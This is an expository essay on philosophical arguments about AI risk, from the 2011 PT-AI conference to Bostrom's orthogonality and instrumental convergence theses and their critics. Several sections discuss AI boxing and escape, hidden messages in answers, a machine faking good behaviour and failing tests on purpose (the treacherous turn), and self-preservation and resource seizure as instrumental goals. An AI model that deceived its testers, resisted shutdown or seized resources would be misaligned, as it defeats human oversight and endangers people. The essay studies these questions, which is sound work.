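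In *Report for "The Reasoner"*, Müller (2011) divided the speakers into two camps. One holds that intelligence requires certain mental properties, such as consciousness or a grasp of meaning, and asks whether machines could have them. The other tries to make machines behave more intelligently without aiming at mental properties. Müller placed Bostrom in the second camp and saw a "move towards respectability" for talk of the singularity, though he reported that much of the discussion was about mental properties. He admitted that organisers see little of their own conferences, but the talk titles support him. Kevin O'Regan explained how to make a robot that feels, Tom Ziemke asked whether robots are embodied, and Antoni Gomila asked in what way human thought is systematic.

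Some of this discussion was indirectly relevant to the risk argument. In an abstract that PT-AI published, Claudius Gros argued that an advanced AI would have to choose its own goals with limited time and computing power, and that emotions serve this purpose in humans. The usual alternative is a utility function, which scores every outcome as a choice machine does. Gros doubted that anyone could write one for a general intelligence, or that the machine could calculate with it fast enough to act. The machines Gros expected might have no fixed top goal. Bostrom's argument that a machine keeps its goal would then not apply to them, but they could still be dangerous, as emotional humans often are.

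After the main conference, the invited speakers met twice more to discuss the current agenda. PT-AI's *Workshops* (2011) suggested computation, representation, embodiment, ethics, consciousness and the frame problem (the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which facts matter when something changes) as topics. The list ended with "etc. etc." and did not mention superintelligence.

### From the conference to print

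The invited speakers could publish in *Minds and Machines*, while everyone else competed for a place in a Springer book. Müller had expected the invited papers to fill two special volumes of the journal. The issue that appeared in summer 2012, *Theory and Philosophy of AI* (Müller 2012), contains five papers. Bostrom wrote about how an agent's intelligence relates to its goals, and Dreyfus about why people expect too much of AI. The other three cover computation, systematic thought and conscious feeling.

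Submitted papers went through two rounds of review. Authors sent anonymous abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words by 8 August 2011 and were due to hear back about three weeks later. In December, speakers could submit full papers, which referees reviewed for *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2012). The book came out in September 2012 with a 2013 copyright. Its first two parts are on computation and cognition, and the chapters about dangerous machines are in the last part, on ethics and society. Armstrong's chapter discusses the risks of an AI that only answers questions and some ways to reduce them.

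### Safety engineering instead of machine ethics

Yampolskiy wrote two chapters of the book and attacked machine ethics as a whole in one of them, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013). He complained that most papers in the field repeat that machines need ethics and then dispute which moral theory to give them. He thought no code could satisfy all of humanity, because people do not share one morality. He did not think copying human behaviour would help either. Allen and two colleagues had discussed a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its moral conduct from a person's. But people sometimes act immorally, and a machine that passed the test would too.

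He wanted machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding" and saw no need for them to debate right and wrong. In a later interview with MIRI, he described the goal of machine ethics as building an artificial ethicist to judge humanity, and said life-or-death decisions worried him most.

The contrast is less sharp than he made it look. Moor had already distinguished full ethical agents, which reason about right and wrong and can justify their choices, from implicit ethical agents, such as automatic pilots, which are designed to avoid harm. Yampolskiy was asking for implicit ethical agents, which Moor counted as part of machine ethics. The objection about moral disagreement also applies to his proposal, because countries disagree about law as well as morality, and somebody has to decide what counts as safe. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed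 basing the new science on maximising what humans value, which requires deciding which humans and which values to include.

The chapter is more useful on confinement. Yampolskiy proposed sealing a superintelligence off from the world and asking it only safe questions, meaning those that people could eventually answer without its help. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, exactly one of which works. Each is equally likely to work and takes three years to test. If she guesses, she has an even chance of losing three years, so a truthful answer saves a year and a half on average. If the answer is false, she is no worse off than after a wrong guess. The answer also fits into one bit, a 0 or 1, which leaves very little room for a hidden message.

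This protection weakens as the number of questions grows. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one course of action from 2²⁰, or just over a million, and people guessing would almost never choose the one the machine preferred. Yampolskiy wanted a panel of trained experts to review each question. They would also have to consider series of questions, since a series can be dangerous even if every question in it is safe.

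Yampolskiy also set the field a "grand challenge" of building a machine that redesigns itself for thousands of generations and gives people a checkable proof that each new version is safe. Proofs matter here because even small risks accumulate over many redesigns. If each redesign independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the safety mechanism, the chance of the mechanism surviving a thousand redesigns would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. He acknowledged that some people thought the challenge impossible. A single bug would void the guarantee, and a short circuit could introduce one into a perfect design.

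Yampolskiy also argued that AGI research is unethical. He wanted review boards, like those that approve medical studies, to identify projects that might lead to uncontrolled AGI so that funders or governments could restrict or ban them, with a possible exception for work on safety. His reasons included that AGI could make humans unnecessary and so lead to their extinction, and that the machines might be conscious and suffer in experiments. Yet on the next page he rejected rights for robots because machines cannot feel pain or can be designed to feel nothing. If so, their suffering is no reason to ban the research; otherwise, he needed a better argument for treating them as expendable.

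### The "singularity paradox"

*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy 2012) surveyed proposals for dealing with superintelligence. The paradox in the title is that people fear superintelligent machines will be too stupid to have common sense. Like Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, a machine ordered to make everyone happy might kill everyone or operate on people's faces to give them permanent smiles. There is no paradox if the machine understands people but has other goals. Yampolskiy noted that one might expect a superintelligence to have common sense by definition, but he did not discuss this further.

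He sorted the proposals into five groups and found problems with all of them. Stopping people from building the machines would take a worldwide ban, and there is no world government to enforce it. Some writers hoped to bring machines into human society through law, trade or even a human upbringing, which he thought made sense only if machines resembled people. He expected any slightly intelligent machine to find all the loopholes in the legal system. That is hard to reconcile with his other chapter, where he asked for law-abiding machines and quoted Hanson at length on why law matters more than values.

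Other writers wanted the machine to restrain itself. Yampolskiy thought that explicit rules would fail because no set of rules covers every situation. He thought a lasting desire to treat people well would very likely work if someone could build it in correctly, but nobody knew how. In the last group, a mixture of indirect approaches, he gave the highest rating to merging people with machines, for example through brain implants. He considered this feasible and likely to succeed, but worried that people would lose their humanity while defending it.

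Yampolskiy was more favourable to confinement, at least as a way to gain time. Most researchers doubted that it could last. By Yampolskiy's count, Yudkowsky had talked his way out in three of the five role-playing games in which he played a confined AI. Yampolskiy answered that nobody had proved escape inevitable, and that prisons make society safer even though some prisoners get out. But unlike one escaped prisoner, a single escaped superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Yampolskiy also favoured confinement because he expected other scientists to accept it, since related work in computer security was well funded and "highly publishable".

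In one passage he looked for reasons machines might need people and so keep them alive. He mentioned "peer-reviewed experiments" that supposedly show human consciousness influencing random number generators. They come from the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, which publishes parapsychology research. He later called the idea that machines would need people highly speculative, but he never questioned the experiments, and they remained in the chapter, which had passed two rounds of review.

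### Copying a brain

Sandberg's chapter, in the part of the book on cognition, is about the feasibility of whole brain emulation and has little on danger. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in great detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Its builders need to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not how the brain as a whole produces thought. The chapter bears on the risk argument because Chalmers had used brain simulation to defend the claim that human-level AI is possible.

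In his conference abstract, Sandberg listed what would have to be true for emulation to work. Everything that matters about a mind must depend on the physical brain, and a computer must be able to calculate what the brain does. There must also be a scale below which the details average out, so that an emulation can ignore them. Weather forecasters, for instance, can ignore single molecules because temperature and pressure capture their combined effect. If the brain has no such scale, any model that stops at a finite level of detail will miss something important.

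Success is also hard to define. The brain is almost certainly chaotic in places, so tiny differences grow quickly, and even an excellent copy would soon be in a different state from the original. Sandberg therefore distinguished degrees of success. A poor emulation might produce brain states but no meaningful behaviour. A better one might behave like a typical human, and a still better one might behave like the person whose brain it copied and have that person's memories. Even then, a philosopher could doubt that it had a mind or that it was the same person.

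Sandberg thought emulation had one clear advantage, which was that its goal appeared to be well defined and researchers might reach it by extending current technology. He wrote that many other approaches to AI have no clear measure of how far away success is, and Dreyfus based his objection on the lack of such a measure.

### First steps and last steps

Dreyfus took the term "first-step fallacy" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation and became one of its main critics. The fallacy is to treat a limited early success as progress along a path that leads all the way to the goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, his paper in the *Minds and Machines* issue, Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by continuing. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* uses a similar image of a monkey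 in a tree, which is a little nearer the moon but will never land on it by climbing.

Bar-Hillel's best-known example, from 1960, shows how a problem can remain after a successful first step. He considered the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box. A translator has to know that the box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Programs of the time could match words and parse simple grammar. Their makers hoped to improve them until they translated well, but a bigger dictionary and a better grammar would not give a program this knowledge of sizes.

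Dreyfus thought that AI researchers in the 1960s had made this mistake on a large scale by unknowingly adopting an old philosophical theory that the mind works by applying rules to representations of facts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written programs that proved theorems in logic, and in 1958 they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense as an enormous collection of facts, but Dreyfus did not believe the collection would ever amount to common sense.

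Dreyfus also criticized the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who rejected explicit representations and built simple insect-like robots that moved around surprisingly well. Brooks then attempted a humanoid robot, Cog, which never came close to human abilities. He had already abandoned the theory that Dreyfus blamed for the earlier failures, so researchers can evidently expect too much from a first step whatever theory they start from.

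Dreyfus treated excitement about the singularity as the latest example. He saw no reason to believe that researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible, so he thought it made no sense to extrapolate progress past the human level. He explained the excitement as religious longing in technological form. In his view, people who believe only in matter want to escape death, so they imagine turning themselves into information. He suggested that they learn to accept and perhaps enjoy their mortality. His explanation may account for some of Kurzweil's appeal, but like Proudfoot's comparison, it is a weak reply to a warning that machines might kill everyone.

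Bostrom answered this kind of scepticism in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He granted that people had often predicted AI too early, but replied that this shows the problem was harder than the pioneers thought, not that AI is impossible or will never arrive. He added that it leaves open how hard the problem is. The Singularity Institute had made much the same argument in its 2010 report.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Dreyfus, who had said only that there was no reason to think AI possible. He and Bostrom could both be right, in which case we could conclude very little from the early history of AI. That would be a serious problem for someone who forecasts a date for superintelligence, but a smaller one for Bostrom, whose case for caution needed only a small probability.

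Dreyfus also went too far if he meant that early success is no evidence at all. Suppose someone thinks a research method has a 10 per cent chance of leading to human-level AI, and that a method which leads there is certain to have early successes, while a dead end has them 80 per cent of the time. After seeing early successes, they should raise the probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12 per cent. The rise is small because dead ends so often have early successes too, and the history Dreyfus recounts is good evidence that they do.

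Progress since 2012 is much stronger evidence against Dreyfus's claim that researchers were getting no nearer to AI. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the estimate was a few minutes. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. These models learn from data and do not depend on handwritten facts and rules, so their success does not vindicate the programs Dreyfus attacked. His logical point also survives, because a sceptic can still argue that success on tasks that are easy to set and score does not lead to human-level intelligence, which needs something those tasks leave out. But the sceptic now has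 to say what that is, since a general appeal to past disappointments is much less convincing than it was.

Moor's closing keynote warned about the opposite mistake. According to Müller, Moor used the name "last-step fallacy" for the argument that nobody should take the first steps in robot ethics because nobody knows whether machines will ever be fully responsible moral agents. The conclusion does not follow, because the makers of a driverless car have to decide how it should behave near pedestrians whether or not any machine ever becomes a moral agent. Moor's point does not conflict with Dreyfus's, since Dreyfus was talking about what a first step proves and Moor about whether it is worth taking.

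One could use Moor's point to defend work on the control problem, since uncertainty about whether superintelligence will arrive is not a sufficient reason to ignore it. The defence is weaker than for robot ethics, because robots already exist and even modest results can make them safer, whereas research on controlling a superintelligence may be of little use if nobody ever builds one. How much of this research is worth doing in advance therefore depends partly on how likely superintelligence is, and Dreyfus and Bostrom disagreed about that.

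## Bostrom's two theses in Minds and Machines, and a later objection

*Minds and Machines* is a quarterly journal on artificial intelligence, philosophy and cognitive science. In 2007 it published a paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that defined intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals across many environments. Some readers therefore already knew the kind of definition Bostrom would use.

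In the 2012 special issue, Müller placed Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* between his own introduction and Dreyfus's paper on first steps. Bostrom's paper is fifteen pages long and contains no proofs. He wrote it by invitation but thanked three anonymous referees, so Müller was probably not the only person who judged it before publication.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom began, as Yudkowsky had, with the variety of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, though they seem very different. An intelligent alien could differ from both far more. It would probably still care about things like food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved, but a machine need not care about any of these.

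An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. Pi has infinitely many digits, so this machine can never finish.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Less formally, he thought that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. On a graph of intelligence against final goals, almost every point would represent a possible agent, including a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi.

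Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and much of the thesis's plausibility comes from this definition. The pi machine uses these skills to calculate digits, just as another machine might use them to cure a disease. If it gets better at them, it calculates more digits, but the improvement itself doesn't give it a new final goal. People who use "intelligence" to include good judgement about what is worth wanting may reject Bostrom's sentence, but they would be rejecting a different claim from the one he made.

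The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals. A goal counts as an agent's own only if it affects the agent's decisions, which may take some intelligence. An agent that badly wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions rules out the pi machine. Bostrom added that the thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice.

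A philosopher might object that a very intelligent machine would discover moral truths and that knowing them would change what it wanted. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, the pi machine could know everything about morality and go on calculating. But many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom described three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true without it. The machine's desire for digits might override any motivation its moral beliefs gave it. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire beliefs that could motivate it. Or it might have nothing like beliefs and desires, and still steer the world towards more digits.

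Bostrom treated rationality similarly. Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who therefore prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position, because the man could still be excellent at planning. A fully rational agent might have to care about people, in which case the pi machine is not fully rational, but the machine would be no less powerful.

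### Five goals that many agents would share

Bostrom thought that people could predict a good deal about what machines will do, even if machines can have almost any goal. Designers who succeed in giving a machine a goal can expect it to pursue that goal, and a machine copied from a human brain might keep some human motives. People who know nothing about a machine's final goal can still predict some of its behavior by asking what would help it achieve almost any goal.

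The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having an urge to do it.

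The first of his five examples is self-preservation. The pi machine need not value its own survival, but it has a reason to keep running because it will then calculate more digits. An agent whose goal does not extend into the future lacks this reason. A machine that can copy itself may also have little reason to protect any particular computer, so the pi machine could let someone destroy one if a copy elsewhere would continue the calculation.

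Bostrom's second example is what he called goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals as they are. He thought it was in a sense more basic than survival for software, since a copy with the same goal would continue the pi machine's work and the same machine with a new goal would not. But he listed four kinds of exception:

- An agent may change its goals to win trust. Suppose another AI lends hardware only to partners that cannot break a promise. The pi machine might make promise-keeping one of its final goals and let the other AI check that it has done so.
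- Others may care about an agent's goals, and the agent may have reason to please or frustrate them.
- An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of a goal may take up a lot of memory and almost never matter, so the agent deletes it.

The third is cognitive enhancement, which includes gaining information. Suppose the pi machine can use one of two algorithms. One would yield 10 trillion digits and the other 4 trillion, but the machine doesn't know which is which. If it picks at random, it can expect 7 trillion. A test that identified the better one would raise this to 10 trillion, so the machine should run the test unless the test uses up computing time worth 3 trillion digits or more. Other knowledge, such as the history of opera, would probably not be worth acquiring.

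Bostrom also noted that an agent with good advisers may not need to know much itself, and that ignorance is sometimes useful. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom thought an agent would have a very strong reason to enhance its cognition if it had fairly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the whole future, and the pi machine could easily be such an agent.

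The fourth instrumental goal is better technology. Faster chips would let the pi machine calculate more digits, but an agent has to weigh the benefits of a new technology against the time and resources needed to develop it and learn to use it. What counts as an improvement also depends on the agent's goals. The English weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have had good reasons, because the looms produced cloth more cheaply and made the weavers' skills less valuable. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might avoid a technology that it had no use for or that could threaten its stability.

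The last of the five is acquiring resources. The pi machine could turn matter and energy into computers, and once it could build a self-replicating spacecraft, it could collect resources from much of the observable universe with a single launch. A machine with a limited goal may still have this reason. If it wanted only the first million digits, it could use extra computers to check them repeatedly, as long as it had no better use for the computers. But an agent that can't easily build such spacecraft may find that expansion takes too many resources, and one that starts late may find that others have already taken everything. Bostrom admitted that he did not fully understand how the reasons would change for a machine that suspected it had powerful rivals.

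Discounting the future might not stop the expansion either. Bostrom made this general point in a footnote. Suppose the machine multiplies the value of anything by *d* for each year of delay, where *d* is slightly below 1. Launching a spacecraft in year *t* uses resources worth *C* and brings in resources worth *V* after *k* years. The launch's net value today is *d*ᵗ(*d*ᵏ*V* − *C*). As *t* grows, *d*ᵗ shrinks towards zero but stays positive, so if a launch is worthwhile this year, an equally good launch will be worthwhile in a million years too. When *d* is 0.99 and the resources take a century to arrive, a launch is worthwhile if *V* is more than about 2.7 times *C*.

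### What the two theses establish together

A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi has a reason to take materials and energy that people need, and to stop anyone who might switch it off, even though its goal sounds harmless. Bostrom accepted that people might arrange things so that the machine got the most digits by behaving well, but he warned that it would destroy them as soon as it expected to get more digits that way.

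Suppose that cooperating with people would certainly give the machine 10¹⁵ digits, and that trying to take over the world would give it 10²⁰ if it succeeded and none if it failed. If the machine maximises the expected number of digits, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 10¹⁵/10²⁰, or one in 100,000. It accepts such poor odds because its goal has no upper limit; a machine whose goal was only 10¹⁵ digits would gain nothing by trying.

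In *Thinking inside the box*, which *Minds and Machines* published later in 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an AI that only answers questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

Neither thesis gives a probability of catastrophe. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligent pi machine is possible, but people may never build one, and designers will normally try to build something more useful. The instrumental convergence thesis gives reasons to expect certain behaviour, but other reasons can outweigh them. To estimate the risk, we would also need to know how likely it is that people will build a superintelligence, that it will have a bad goal, and that they will lose control of it. Bostrom estimated none of these in the paper. He concluded only that people cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share their values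 or leave them alone.

Other writers have not always kept to this modest conclusion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a switch from the claim that intelligent machines could have bad goals to a stronger claim about how likely this is. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom went further than in the paper and described existential catastrophe as the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, though he hedged the claim.

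### Two senses of "intelligence"

Nine years after he edited the special issue, Müller co-wrote a criticism of how people use the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed the case for existential risk from two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.

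Müller and Cannon thought that both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. People who imagine a superintelligence escaping human control usually imagine something like human intelligence, but much greater. Müller and Cannon called this general intelligence, and they thought it included the ability to ask whether one's goals are good. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is only the skill of achieving whatever goals one has. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

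Müller and Cannon then tried using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the pi machine could consider whether calculating pi was worthwhile. People sometimes ask such questions and change their lives as a result, so Müller and Cannon found it odd that a far more intelligent being would not.

Müller and Cannon doubted that a machine with only instrumental intelligence would be dangerous. A chess program can beat any human but has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compared a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They thought that a machine able to reconsider the problem like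 the general had more than instrumental intelligence, and they saw no good reason why it could consider everything except whether its goal was good.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in the same year with *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepted that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, but agreed with Bostrom that it would judge any change by that goal and so would nearly always keep it. Häggström allowed for exceptions like those on Bostrom's list. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy a paperclip-making machine and every paperclip it found, but promise to preserve a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine switched to protecting ecosystems. The machine would then change its goal to get more paperclips.

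The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why such a machine could not see that another goal was better and abandon its own. Häggström answered that a machine that did this must have had a different goal all along, roughly to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. The answer is consistent, but it makes the claim true by definition, and only for agents with a fixed final goal.

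Müller and Cannon had also listed thoughts that believers in the risk argument seem to think a superintelligent Go player could not have, such as the thought that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. Häggström replied that the machine could consider this thought and reject it as false, just as more intelligent agents are less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone would leave the number of wins unchanged, then killing everyone is not bad in that sense.

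Anyone who believes in objective moral facts will object to this use of "bad", and Häggström accepted that moral realism left some issues unsettled. The machine might know that killing everyone would reduce happiness, but knowing this would change its plans only if it cared about happiness. Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore strongest if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who understands them.

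Bostrom's paper contains an answer even to that, since a machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever ability is needed to understand such facts fully. Müller and Cannon could reply that this machine would not have general intelligence. But a machine far better than people at engineering, strategy and persuasion, and worse at ethics, could still overpower them, so the risk argument does not require general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense. They accepted that a very capable instrumental AI could do great damage. They also admitted they might be wrong, and thought the stakes high enough to justify further work.

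### Learning what to want

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) began from a practical difficulty that Bostrom had recognised: nobody can write down a complicated goal completely. Even for a goal like making paperclips, someone has to decide whether to count staples, clips too small to hold paper, and clips in a computer simulation. Petersen inferred that a superintelligence with a complicated goal would have to learn what its goal was.

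It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. Learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and if a machine already has a standard for judging its goal, that standard looks like its real final goal. Petersen thought coherence could serve as a standard without being a goal. People often make a vague aim, such as being happy, more definite by finding a version that fits well with their other aims and what they know, and a machine might do the same.

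Petersen then argued that coherent reasoning leads towards ethics. Parfit's man illustrates the first step, as does Hortense, a woman with the same indifference imagined by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one odd person. Petersen concluded that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

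A machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, so it would have to cooperate with both. Petersen extended this to the machine's designers, whose intentions gave it its goal, and then to other people, whose goals are not sharply separate from the designers' goals. The machine would end up trying to fit everyone's goals together, which he thought was probably just what ethical reasoning is.

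The extension backwards is the weakest step. Evolution shaped people to have children, yet people who understand this still use contraception. Designers, unlike evolution, have intentions, but a machine could likewise understand what its makers wanted without adopting it. The lack of a sharp line also proves little by itself. Day and night have no sharp line between them, but noon is still different from midnight. Similarly, a machine might treat its own copies very differently from human strangers.

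Petersen put the probability that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because his argument depends on several claims all being true. Six independent claims that are each 82 per cent likely, for example, have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true. He also made an exception for goals simple enough to program directly. The pi machine fits this exception better than the paperclip maker, because mathematicians can define the digits of pi exactly. If someone built the pi machine, Petersen's argument would give little reason to expect it to become ethical.

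### How far goals converge

More recent critics have focused on the instrumental convergence thesis. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, distinguished the claim that resources, technology and so on would be useful to an agent that had them from the claim that the agent will probably try to get them. Bostrom had conflated the two. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad made the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The risk argument depends on the second claim, about what machines will try to do.

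Gallow tested that claim mathematically. He represented an agent's desires as a function that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for states the agent likes better. He then imagined picking the desires at random and asked what a perfectly rational agent would choose. If the agent has *n* options and picks one of them with a probability above 1/*n*, its rationality makes that option more likely than a random choice would, even though nobody knows what the agent wants.

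For example, suppose an agent can choose outcome A now, or keep its options open and choose between B and C later. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best. The agent will keep its options open whenever B or C is best, or two times out of three. If it were choosing only between A and B, it would choose each half the time.

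Gallow found that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that leave more options for later, leave less to chance, and preserve its present desires. The last of these is one of Bostrom's five examples, but Gallow found no general tendency towards the other four: survival, self-improvement, better technology and more resources. He concluded that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also distinguished keeping options open from gaining power, although in some situations the same action does both.

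Random desires may not be a good model of the desires that matter. The pi machine wants as much as possible of something that takes computers to produce, so it has a clear reason to want more computers. Nearly all of Bostrom's examples follow this pattern because they involve counting or making things. A function that assigns an unrelated random number to each state of the world does not. If goals like the pi machine's are common among the machines people build, Bostrom's predictions could be right about those machines even if they are wrong about random desires. Gallow assumed randomness mainly for the sake of argument and noted that training a machine for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task. He thought further progress would require more empirical work and less speculation.

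Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author disputed the claim that rational agents tend to keep their goals, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require it. Suppose the pi machine changes its goal to calculating digits of another number. After the change, calculating digits of pi is no longer its goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. One possible reply is that the machine makes the change while it still has its old goal and can foresee that it will calculate fewer digits of pi, so the change is as bad a choice as breaking its own computers.

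In *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asked what it means for an action to promote a goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has no such reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Sharadin pointed out that philosophers had often argued from reasons that people share whatever their goals, usually to hopeful conclusions. John Rawls, for example, thought that everyone has reason to want certain basic goods, and used this to defend principles of justice. Bostrom used the same idea to argue for a frightening conclusion.

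Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring enormous resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argued that two existing kinds of account of promotion, one based on probability and one based on how well an action fits a goal, both fail to support this premise. He concluded that instrumental convergence gives people no reason to be scared. That conclusion seems too strong. If the pi machine compares the expected number of digits from each plan, we can predict its choice without deciding what "promotes" means. But it has to compare whole plans, including what happens if they fail, and a plan to seize all the world's computers may compare badly.

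Even a machine that seeks power may stop well short of killing everyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compared such machines to states, which often want power but don't usually try to destroy all their competitors, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is reassuring about a machine that cares at least a little about people, but the pi machine doesn't care about them at all and would spare them only if they were useful to it or too much trouble to remove.

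### Danaher and the treacherous turn

John Danaher, who taught law in Galway, drew on the philosophy of religion to examine the argument in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), also published in *Minds and Machines*. Bringsjord and his co-authors had already accused believers in the singularity of relying on faith. Danaher was more sympathetic. He granted many of Bostrom's claims and wanted to strengthen the argument by removing a flaw.

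He concentrated on what Bostrom's 2014 book calls the "treacherous turn". Bostrom argued, as the Singularity Institute had in 2010, that an unfriendly AI might fake good behaviour until it was powerful. An obvious safety check, testing the AI many times in a sealed, simulated world before releasing it, might therefore not work. The AI might also fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities, or even let its programmers destroy it if it expected them to replace it with another machine with similar goals.

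Danaher thought this resembled a reply to the problem of evil made by religious philosophers called sceptical theists. William Rowe had described a deer that suffers unseen in a forest fire. He argued that its suffering seems to serve no good purpose, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists reject the inference from "seems to serve no purpose" to "probably serves none". They argue that people understand only a small part of reality and morality, so God may have reasons that people cannot grasp.

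Sceptical theists doubt that apparently pointless evil is really pointless, and Bostrom doubts that an apparently kind machine is really kind. Both refuse to infer how things are from how they seem, because human minds are limited compared with a far greater one. Danaher recognised other differences too. God is supposed to have created everything and to have unlimited power, but neither would be true of a superintelligence merely because it existed.

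The comparison matters because critics think sceptical theism would leave its adherents unable to make ordinary moral decisions. Almost anyone who found a badly injured child tied to a tree would untie the child and call an ambulance. But someone who believes that any suffering may be necessary for a greater good has no way of knowing whether helping would make things better or worse.

Danaher thought that the treacherous turn posed a smaller but still significant problem. It affects only what people can learn about AI, but it may leave them unable to trust anything they observe about it. If a machine can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one might already exist. He suggested that Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could be waiting for a chance to act. Years of useful service would not rule this out, because a machine with long-term plans might be useful for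 years before carrying them out.

Danaher drew two opposite conclusions and did not choose between them. If suspicion of Watson is absurd, people should give up or revise the idea that leads to it. He compared that idea to Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is correct but sensibly ignored by everyone in daily life. If Bostrom is right about how strange a superintelligence's plans could be, people should be even more frightened than Bostrom is and stop all AI research. Danaher wanted both sides to say how much weight a mere possibility deserves.

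One answer is that the comparison with the sunrise leaves out the reason for suspicion. Unlike the sun, a machine that understands it is being tested may have a reason to behave differently when people are watching, much as a restaurant may clean its kitchen before an inspection. We can distrust a good report from an inspection the restaurant expected and still trust most of what we learn from experience.

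A safety test is more informative when dangerous machines are less likely to pass it. Suppose a machine has a 50 per cent chance of being safe before testing, and safe machines always pass. If dangerous machines pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability of safety to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 per cent. If dangerous machines always pass, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Testing a machine that cannot plan a deception is much more like the first case, so we can accept the treacherous turn as a serious problem for superintelligence without distrusting every machine.

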